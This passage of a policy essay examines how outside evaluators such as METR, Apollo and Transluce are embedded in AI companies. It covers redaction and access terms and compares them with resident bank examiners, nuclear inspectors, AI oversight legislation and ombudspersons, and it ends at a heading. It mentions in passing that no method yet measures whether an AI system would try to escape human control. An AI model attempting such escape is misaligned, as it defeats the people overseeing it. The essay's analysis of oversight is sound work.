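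Most of the newer contracts limit redaction. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and can require redactions only within categories set in advance. But Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within a category, so the limit depends partly on its own restraint. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. This rule may be hard to enforce, because a company that disliked a finding could usually point to something confidential in the evidence. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly.

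Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This removes much of what the public might gain from embedding, because Apollo's argument was largely about risks that arise before release. The committee, which can delay a release, will still receive the full, unredacted findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out disclosure periods, under which OpenAI can ask an evaluator to delay publication.

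Short contracts leave open whether the evaluator will return. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its six-person team four months inside the company. Short contracts are sensible for a trial, and they let the evaluator leave too. But they also let a company that is unhappy with an evaluator wait for the contract to end and invite someone else, without having to throw anyone out.

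The main terms compare as follows.

| Engagement | What the evaluator could see | Company's control over publication | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | No approval of the final text; each company could withhold its information or leave silently | Its conclusions, and any redactions it considered highly relevant |
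| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the text | That OpenAI had approved it, and what this meant |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; redaction within set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Its findings, apart from redacted material |
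| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 (Mowshowitz) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Redaction of confidential information; attestation or independent proof for employees' statements | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, November 2026 (Mowshowitz) | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay | Its findings, within those limits |
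| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models | What OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 (Mowshowitz) | Models' internal workings | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay | Findings as the work progresses |

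Evaluators did not gain independence steadily over the year. In May, OpenAI had no right to approve METR's report on four companies, but in June, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report on a single model. A company may be more willing to give up control over a report that also covers other companies.

### How relationships shaped the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about what an evaluator gives up to keep companies cooperating. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft for their information, not their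 approval, and made minor edits in response.

METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this reliance had influenced the project's design and smaller decisions.

Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave without METR telling the public. This made joining less risky for companies that had never done anything like it, and METR might otherwise have had fewer participants. But the company with the most worrying private report would have had the most reason to leave. Readers of a report produced this way learn about the companies that chose to stay, and can't tell whether another left because of what METR found. The option to leave also gave companies a strong bargaining position when they discussed the private reports with METR.

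METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It mentioned them in the public report only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where. Each omission may have been harmless, but vivid details influence readers, and removing several of them can leave readers less concerned than the full evidence would.

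Finally, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Such cuts can each be reasonable and still make a report too favourable if the reviewer keeps flattering claims that are equally weak. METR did not say whether it had held flattering claims to the same standard.

It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. That probably made it easier for rivals to take part together, but it kept the public from learning which company managed risks best, and so weakened the reward for doing so.

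A simple rule helps to explain why even an evaluator who cares only about the public might make such concessions. The evaluator publishes a criticism if

B > q × V

B is the public benefit of publishing a criticism, V is the public benefit of keeping access to the company, and q is how much publication raises the chance of losing that access. In an invented example, a minor criticism has a B of 4, V is 30, and q is 10 percentage points. The expected loss from publishing, qV, is 3, which is less than 4, so the evaluator publishes. If deeper access raises V to 60, the expected loss rises to 6 and the evaluator leaves the criticism out. The evaluator would publish a criticism with a B of 50 in either case.

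The rule predicts that evaluators will drop minor points but keep their main conclusions, which is roughly what METR described. It also suggests that better access can make evaluators more cautious, because they have more to lose. Making it embarrassing for a company to end an engagement would lower q. If publishing added only 5 percentage points to the chance of losing the deeper access, the expected loss would fall back to 3 and the evaluator would publish the criticism. A silent exit raises q, because it lets a company leave without embarrassment.

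An evaluator's sense of what counts as minor may also shift, and the formula doesn't account for this. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, people who had advised one side recognised only a small part of the effect this had on their own judgement. METR stood by its claims and conclusions, and its openness about the process is evidence of good faith, but evaluators can't disclose concessions they don't know they made.

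METR did not think the project provided robust accountability. It wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### What Anthropic redacted in November 2026

METR's closer access to Anthropic soon led to a report that tested the arrangement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research, which matters because a company that automated such research might develop more powerful models faster than anyone could check them.

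METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

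For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the set categories EconoTimes described in October. Those categories may be very wide, or the assessment may have had separate terms. Either way, METR's evidence had little formal protection, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If its methods for speeding up research became public, other developers could copy them, which might increase the very risk that METR was assessing. Reuters' sources pointed to the underlying problem that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what someone would need to judge a model's risk. For example, how much AI speeds up a company's research is both a competitive advantage and a warning sign.

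METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. This makes the redactions matter more, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, and the public can't check.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had raised a related concern in September, writing in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the science did not yet support describing evaluators as "verifying" and "auditing" companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make precise claims that an evaluator could prove false. A financial auditor can withhold a client's records and still tell readers which accounting rules the client met, but an AI evaluator who withholds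 the evidence is asking readers to trust a judgement, so doubts about the evaluator's independence matter more.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic report more strongly, writing that it did not think "the report adequately supports its conclusion". Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample, questions and framing made it poor evidence about risk.

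METR based that criticism partly on private material. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions. METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. This access made the criticism better informed, and METR still published it. Five months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access, which suggests that a sharp public disagreement doesn't always end a relationship.

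NPR reported that the November assessment, despite its redactions, had prompted concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

Outsiders would be more reassured if an independent person could read the unredacted version. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will read Transluce's unredacted findings, but its members are OpenAI directors. A second evaluator with no stake in the first one's conclusions might be a better reader, if the company trusted them with the same confidential information.

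### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

When Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too small, too easy to remove and too closely tied to Anthropic, including through friendships and the sources of its donations. Gyges's objections about staffing, free tokens and revocable access are easier to test against the terms that followed than the objection about ties.

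Gyges pointed out that METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. METR can probably afford to grow, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But even with that money, it can't quickly find or train people with the right skills, and it also has work at OpenAI and elsewhere. For now, the embedded team at Anthropic is only six people.

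Six people could still learn a lot if they chose what to look at. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its recorded conversations, someone who reads 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If it misbehaves in only one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3%. A small team can therefore find common problems by sampling but will miss many rare ones, and the most dangerous behaviour may be rare. AI tools could help by reading far more transcripts than people can, if evaluators can trust the tools.

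None of this works if the company picks the sample. OpenAI's terms for METR are fairly good in this respect. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run and can revise its searches as it learns more, but it can't switch to another run if the first turns out uninteresting. Gyges is right that six people could not monitor everything Anthropic does, and they would do better to examine a few important claims closely.

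METR refuses cash from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does accept free tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models. METR says it makes "use of significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argued that tokens worth millions of dollars were a form of financial dependence, even though METR would never resell them.

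An evaluator can't test a model without running it, so free tokens for a test are part of access, and charging for them would mostly give companies a way to make testing expensive. Free tokens for unrelated research are more like a gift. If a company withdrew them, METR would have to buy its own or do less research, and everyone on its staff would notice. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR could come closer to meeting this standard by paying for the tokens it uses in general research, which its recent fundraising might allow. It could also publish the value of its free tokens so that readers could judge how much it would lose without them.

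Transluce has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale, in which OpenAI pays for its computing. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Gyges ranked revocable access last among the objections, but it is the one the published terms address least. An evaluator who displeases the company can lose their place, and METR's staff know this. Gyges wanted Anthropic at least to sign a legal agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. The later terms provide some protection against censorship: METR can publish without a veto, Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their work, and Transluce can take disputes to directors. An evaluator could use these rights to hurt a company that ends the arrangement badly. But the announced terms don't oblige either company to let an evaluator stay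 or return, whereas a bank can't send its examiners home.

METR has not claimed the authority that Gyges says it lacks. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work with AI companies as informal pilots, for which the companies had provided computing credits, and called for formal arrangements and commitments on access. In 2026 METR still warned readers that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was not oversight they could rely on, though it defended the evaluation as a useful step towards something stronger. Transluce similarly wrote that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight. Gyges's argument is therefore stronger against Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than against METR's work.

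Filling some of the remaining gap is up to governments. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how they could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public money could replace free tokens and pay for larger teams, but companies could still revoke access just as easily unless the law also required them to let the evaluators in.

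## Resident examiners in banks and nuclear plants

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors called *resident examiners*, government officials who work permanently at the bank they supervise. *Resident inspectors* do the same job at nuclear plants. Like METR's team at Anthropic, these officials spend their days among the people they check and depend on them for explanations, but they have a legal right to be there, which METR's team lacks. Their record shows how much that right protects an overseer's judgement and which problems it doesn't solve.

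### How bank supervision works

According to the Federal Reserve's *Banking Supervision and Regulation*, the OCC supervises national banks, while the Fed supervises bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the states supervise most other banks. At the largest banks, the OCC and the Fed each keep a team that works on one bank all year, often from an office inside it.

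An OCC examiner can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep that advice out of court, but Congress lets a bank keep that right when it shows the advice to its supervisor. An AI company has no such assurance when it opens its files to a private evaluator, so its lawyers have a legitimate reason to withhold some documents.

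Banks pay for much of this supervision. The OCC charges each national bank a fee based mainly on its size, and the bank can't bargain over the fee or withhold it after a harsh report. But a bank can still move to a more accommodating supervisor by changing its charter, the licence it operates under, so the fixed fee doesn't fully protect the OCC from pressure. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after the OCC had looked harder at its property appraisals and the Fed had criticised one of its main types of loan. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. Congress later abolished the office.

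After an examination, the examiners discuss their findings with managers, and the agency reports to the bank's board. The examiners rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements, and give it an overall rating known as CAMELS. That rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can buy other banks. If the examiners find problems, the agency may ask for a written commitment to fix them. For more serious problems, it can issue binding orders, remove executives or end the bank's deposit insurance.

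A bank that disagrees with its examiners can argue its case with them and then appeal to agency officials who took no part in the decision, but it usually has to comply in the meantime. The rating is confidential by law, so neither side can publish it. Secrecy does less harm here than at an AI company, because the people who read the full report have the power to act on it. An evaluator embedded at an AI company can't order the company to do anything, and may have very little influence if the report is heavily redacted.

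### Deference at the New York Fed

Examiners with all these powers still missed or tolerated many of the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why. Dudley gave him unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

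Staff told Beim that examiners deferred to the banks they supervised. They also said that people were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus greatly weakened strong conclusions. One reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people willing to dissent and rewarding them for it.

Legal power over a bank helps examiners who fear the bank, but it does nothing to stop them from dropping a finding because a superior doesn't want to hear it.

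Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disputed this, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and *This American Life* published parts of them in September 2014.

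One recording concerned a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that the head of the Fed's team had called legal but shady. After the examiners had questioned Goldman about it, one of them suggested assuring the bank that their questions weren't criticism, because they didn't want to discourage it from disclosing such things in future. In the friendly-boards model, an overseer has to worry about this because the executive is free to stay silent, but Goldman's supervisors worried about it even though they had legal authority over the bank. They may have been right to, since examiners can demand any document they know about but need help to learn what to ask for.

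The New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and had fired Segarra purely because of her performance. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, and an appeals court upheld that decision the following year. The law she sued under protects employees who report possible violations of laws and regulations, but the policy she accused Goldman of lacking was a matter of Fed guidance. The courts therefore never decided whether the Fed had treated her fairly.

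The recordings come from one employee who was in dispute with her superiors, and journalists chose which minutes to broadcast. But Beim had heard similar accounts from other people two years before the employee arrived. Together, the recordings and Beim's report make it hard to blame the deference on a few individuals, or to believe that the report quickly fixed it.

Other failures had less to do with deference. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office in 2012, although dozens of OCC and Fed examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the OCC had not noticed when the office's regular reports stopped arriving. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to a review by Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision. Barr concluded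 that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get the problems fixed.

The Fed has since taken a different lesson from Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. In October 2025 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, announced plans to cut the Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. The next month the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The collapse gives some support to this approach, because a long list of minor findings can hide the one that matters. But it would suit AI overseers less well. The risks of an AI model are much harder to measure than a bank's losses, which show up in its accounts, so an AI overseer often has little to examine except the company's procedures.

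### The same banks under different examiners

Stories about individual banks can't show how much the choice of overseer usually matters. Measuring that would require sending two kinds of examiner to the same bank and comparing their ratings, which Congress came close to arranging by accident.

Most US banks have a state charter, and therefore both a state and a federal supervisor. To spare them two inspections a year, a 1994 law let the supervisors take turns. A state examiner inspects the bank, and 12 or 18 months later someone from the Fed or the FDIC does. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this alternation to compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave each bank between 1996 and 2010. In simplified form, they estimated

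Rating = the bank's usual rating + the effect of that quarter + β × F + chance

Here F is 1 if the examiner is federal and 0 if state, so β is the effect of having a federal rather than a state examiner. Comparing different banks would be misleading, because banks choose their charters and a risky bank might choose a lenient supervisor. The alternation avoids this problem because each bank can be compared with itself. And because the turns followed the calendar, federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

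Federal examiners were much stricter. The 2013 version of the paper shows who was responsible when a rating changed:

| Change in rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Among banks that alternated between state and Fed examiners, the Fed made 73% of the downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 points after its first federal examination and recovered by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed. These changes are small because most examinations left the rating unchanged, but the gap between federal and state ratings was about a third of the amount by which a single bank's rating typically varied over time. The gap was widest for the quality of management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

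The true difference may have been even larger. In the two quarters before a federal visit, some banks began to record more bad loans and lower profits, so they looked better prepared when federal examiners arrived. Federal examiners may also have marked banks down a little extra because they expected the states to be lenient.

Strictness alone doesn't show which examiners were right, but under federal examiners, banks admitted to more bad loans and held more capital, while their lending grew just as fast. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks were more likely to fall behind on repaying government rescue money. The published version is slightly more cautious than the draft. According to its abstract, the inconsistency between examiners "may" make regulation less effective.

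Agarwal and colleagues found that the evidence didn't fit the idea that state and federal examiners worked like a good cop and a bad cop, with bankers confiding in the friendlier state examiners because they feared the federal ones. State examiners partly reversed federal downgrades, which a partner would be unlikely to do, and they were most lenient when the local economy was doing badly and banks most needed watching. Supervision experts whom the economists consulted knew of no extra information that banks had disclosed as a result. Ratings don't record what bankers told examiners informally, but if rapport was bringing state examiners useful information, it wasn't making their banks safer than strictness would have.

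Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor the economists tested. State examiners seem to have gone easier on banks when being strict might have led to local job losses, and their agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The economists found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs in banking.

This helps reconcile the study with the research on closed OCC offices, in which banks took more risks after their supervisors moved away. An OCC examiner who worked nearby still answered to a national agency, while a state examiner answered to a government that would suffer if the bank stopped lending. Being near a bank may do less harm than having an employer that needs the bank to prosper. AI overseers face similar pressures, since the US government's testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote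 American business, and California collects a lot of tax from the companies it might regulate.

The banks in the study were mostly small, and their examiners visited periodically. The study therefore provides little evidence about how far resident teams at the largest banks come to identify with the banks they oversee, though the pressure from above would presumably affect those teams too.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

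Until the late 1970s, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) visited plants from regional offices for a few days at a time and relied heavily on the plants' records. The NRC began stationing inspectors at plants in 1978. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, it extended the programme to every operating site, usually with at least two inspectors.

The NRC's rules on access include much of what embedded AI evaluators would probably want. A plant has to give resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Plant staff can't warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. Employers can't punish workers for giving the NRC information, or make them sign agreements that discourage it. OpenAI's rules on who may talk to Apollo's evaluators are much more restrictive.

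The NRC also tries to keep its inspectors from getting too close to the plants they oversee. They can normally spend no more than seven years at one site, and they can't own shares in the companies that run the plants. The agency's conduct rules restrict how they socialise with plant staff, which can be hard on an inspector's family in a small town where the plant is the main employer.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that embedded evaluation copies the nuclear model but has not earned the same trust. The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on embedding, and many of its twelve member organisations employ former AI company staff or take money from charities whose donors invested in AI companies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an oil-industry watchdog with similar ties, and applies METR's own test of whether full disclosure would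 give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust" in an assessment.

Industry funding doesn't always compromise oversight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but those companies must pay regardless of what its inspectors find. A donor, by contrast, can stop funding an AI evaluator whose reports hurt the donor's investments. A donor who gave a large sum in advance, with no say over how the evaluator used it, would raise less concern than one who decided each year whether to keep giving.

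### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid leaking from the cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which wasn't designed to contain the reactor's very high pressure, still held back the water. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly and might have been badly damaged.

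The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. They knew that boric acid was coating the air coolers inside the reactor building and that rusty particles kept clogging the filters of its radiation monitors, but an NRC task force later found that they had not recognised what these signs meant. They seem to have treated the signs as separate maintenance nuisances, as the plant's own staff did. The inspectors may have shared the staff's outlook or simply not known enough about boric acid, but nothing suggests that they were protecting friends.

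The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also misled them. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the reactor's condition, even though lying to a federal inspector was a crime.

NRC headquarters made the most troubling decision. In autumn 2001, staff who were worried about cracks at plants of this type drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of December for an inspection. The NRC instead let the plant run until mid-February. Its inspector general concluded in December 2002 that it had done so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this.

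Shorter postings at the plant or stricter rules on socialising would not have prevented that compromise, because the people who made it worked far away in Maryland. At Davis-Besse, as in the study of state bank examiners, concern about the economic cost of acting may have mattered more than personal friendship.

Political pressure on the NRC has grown since. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules, including its system for overseeing reactors, to remove unnecessary burdens. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Supporters of the order argue that excessive caution has denied Americans clean and reliable power. An inspector's legal right to enter a plant doesn't protect the agency that has to act on the inspector's findings from political pressure.

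Nuclear companies also check each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies to review each plant. In September 2026, Elon Musk similarly suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. Curi reported that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. Nuclear operators have fewer secrets to steal, and their peer reviewers work alongside a regulator that can close a plant.

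### Who may evaluate AI companies under the law

The European Union has come closest to giving AI evaluators legal powers. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

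The Commission published draft rules for these evaluations in March 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, analyses them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). Under the draft, the Commission could demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It could also make the company turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. None of the published contracts at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to grant powers this broad.

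The draft is weaker on independence. In choosing experts, the Commission would only have to consider whether they had shared owners, managers, staff, resources or contracts with the company during the previous 12 months. Uuk points out that these criteria omit research funding and free computing, two of the ties that worry METR's critics. The draft also does not require experts to declare their interests, or the Commission to publish what an evaluation found. Uuk accepts that strict rules could exclude many of the few people qualified to do the work, and proposes phasing the rules in.

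Even a stronger version would not create resident examiners, because the Commission would send experts to evaluate particular models and they would leave when they finished. These experts could have far more power than METR has at Anthropic and still know much less about which documents to ask for.

US federal law gives nobody comparable powers. An executive order described in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) let companies decide whether to take part in the reviews. A White House official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and could slow down their own models if they thought the situation was dire. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, replied in effect that the companies' efforts were good but depended entirely on their goodwill.

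Two bills in Congress would change this. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models and that developers be required to take part before releasing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would rely on private evaluators instead. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee them, and would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, funding and the loss of a licence. *The Frontier Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the bill creates this position in a single line among its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would choose the official, so the evaluators' licences would depend on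 someone a political appointee could dismiss at will.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating private evaluators as "independent verification organizations". The scheme is far from bank supervision. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and a developer that does can choose and pay it. The fee must be at a reasonable market rate and can't depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

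The ban on fees that depend on the result removes only the most direct form of pressure. In Gujarat, a plant that disliked an auditor's readings could hire someone else the next year without attaching any condition to this year's fee. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, says evaluators have described the same worry to her. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes her account of their reasoning: "we want them to let us back in." The agency can suspend an organisation whose conflicts of interest impair its independence, and it could, for example, treat heavy reliance on one client as such a conflict.

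On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced a stronger bill, AB 1, the ASSURE Act. It would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend California's existing AI rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supported the bill, assuming its sponsors would fix some technical flaws, and expected it to pass in a similar form. If it does, an AI company operating in California could no longer end outside scrutiny just by letting a contract lapse, though much would depend on who chose the auditor.

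### What a contract could copy

AI companies can adopt much of the resident supervision model without waiting for a law. Some features would work nearly as well in a contract as in a law, while others depend on a government that can punish people.

| Feature of resident supervision | Could a contract copy it? |
|---|---|
| Access like an employee's, and talks with staff that the company doesn't hear about | Yes |
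| Limits on time at one site and on socialising | Yes; evaluators could adopt these alone |
| Fees the company can't bargain over | Yes, if several companies paid into a common fund that chose the evaluators |
| Protection for staff who speak to the overseer | Partly; the company could promise it, but staff would need a way to enforce the promise |
| A right to stay | Partly; the company could agree to a long term and a costly exit, but could still pay to leave |
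| Sharing legal advice without losing the right to keep it out of court | Not reliably |
| Criminal penalties for lying or obstruction | No |
| Power to order changes or stop operations | Only as far as the company agrees to be bound |

The easiest improvement would be to let any employee talk to an evaluator in private. It needs no new institution, and the NRC's rules show that a dangerous industry with many secrets can operate this way. OpenAI would reasonably want to protect confidential information, but it could do that when it reviews the evaluator's draft, without learning who said what.

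A right to stay is harder to write into a contract. Suppose OpenAI gave Apollo a three-year term instead of four months, and had to give six months' notice and publish its reasons before ending the arrangement early. Apollo would have less to fear from a critical report, and could keep working during the notice period. But OpenAI could still break the contract, and Apollo might not be able to afford to sue.

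Promises to a public official would be stronger. OpenAI has already made some to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who don't depend on the company for their jobs or for the money to sue it. An AI company could include its evaluators' access in a similar commitment, which the attorneys general could enforce without a new law. But they are elected, and voters in a state that depends on the industry may not always want them to enforce it.

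## Ombudspersons

An engineer who notices that a safety test used the wrong model version may want to ask someone whether the problem is worth reporting, and what would happen if they reported it, before telling an evaluator, the safety team or a regulator. Many universities, companies and government agencies appoint an ombudsperson, or *ombuds*, partly for conversations like this.

### What happens when someone brings a concern

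The ombudsperson begins by explaining what they will keep confidential, then helps the engineer separate what they saw from what they suspect. The two then go through the engineer's options, which are to speak to the person who ran the test, go to the safety team, file a formal report, contact a state authority or wait. The engineer chooses, and the ombudsperson contacts a manager only if the engineer agrees.

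Withholding the engineer's name may not be enough to protect them. If only four people knew which version the test used, a manager who hears about the mistake can narrow the source to those four. The ombudsperson could instead suggest that the company compare version numbers for every safety test that quarter, which would uncover the mistake without pointing to anyone.

The ombudsperson can also wait for a pattern before reporting a concern. If people from three teams describe rushed tests, the ombudsperson can tell the directors that several teams lack the time to check their work. Reporting a pattern protects sources better than reporting a single incident, but the report is vaguer, and the pattern may emerge only after the model's release. On a safety team of a dozen people, there may never be enough visitors to the ombudsperson to keep any one of them anonymous.

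### The four standards

The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) lists four principles for this work: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality.

*Independence* keeps other departments from steering the ombudsperson. Revisions that the International Ombuds Association proposed in January 2026 address reporting to the top of the organisation and holding no other job that could compromise the role. The International Ombudsman Association's older *Standards of Practice* gives the ombudsperson sole discretion over whether and how to act on a concern. At an AI company, though, the top of the organisation may be the chief executive who most wants the release, so reporting to a committee of outside directors would probably be safer.

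*Impartiality* means taking nobody's side, which protects the ombudsperson's access to managers as well as staff. A manager accused of rushing a test may explain the pressure behind the deadline to someone who isn't building a case against them. But an impartial ombudsperson can't campaign against a release, even one they think is dangerous.

*Informality* keeps the ombudsperson out of formal investigations, so people can come before they are sure that anything is wrong.

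*Confidentiality* does the most to encourage people to share information. UC Santa Cruz's *Standards of Practice* promises that its ombuds keep no permanent records about visitors and share nothing outside the office without permission. The International Ombudsman Association's *Code of Ethics* allows one exception, for an apparent "imminent risk of serious harm". That exception suits a threat of violence better than a doubt about an AI model, because the model might become dangerous only after months of further training. An AI company and its ombudsperson would need to agree in advance on what counts as imminent and who could give technical advice without learning the visitor's name.

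US courts may not respect an ombudsperson's promise of confidentiality. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to let an aircraft maker withhold its ombudsman's communications from a former employee who was suing it. On 9 February 2026 the American Bar Association urged states to pass a model law, the Organizational Ombuds Practices Act. The International Ombuds Association hopes the law will give the role a firmer legal basis.

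### Why an ombudsperson can't decide or punish

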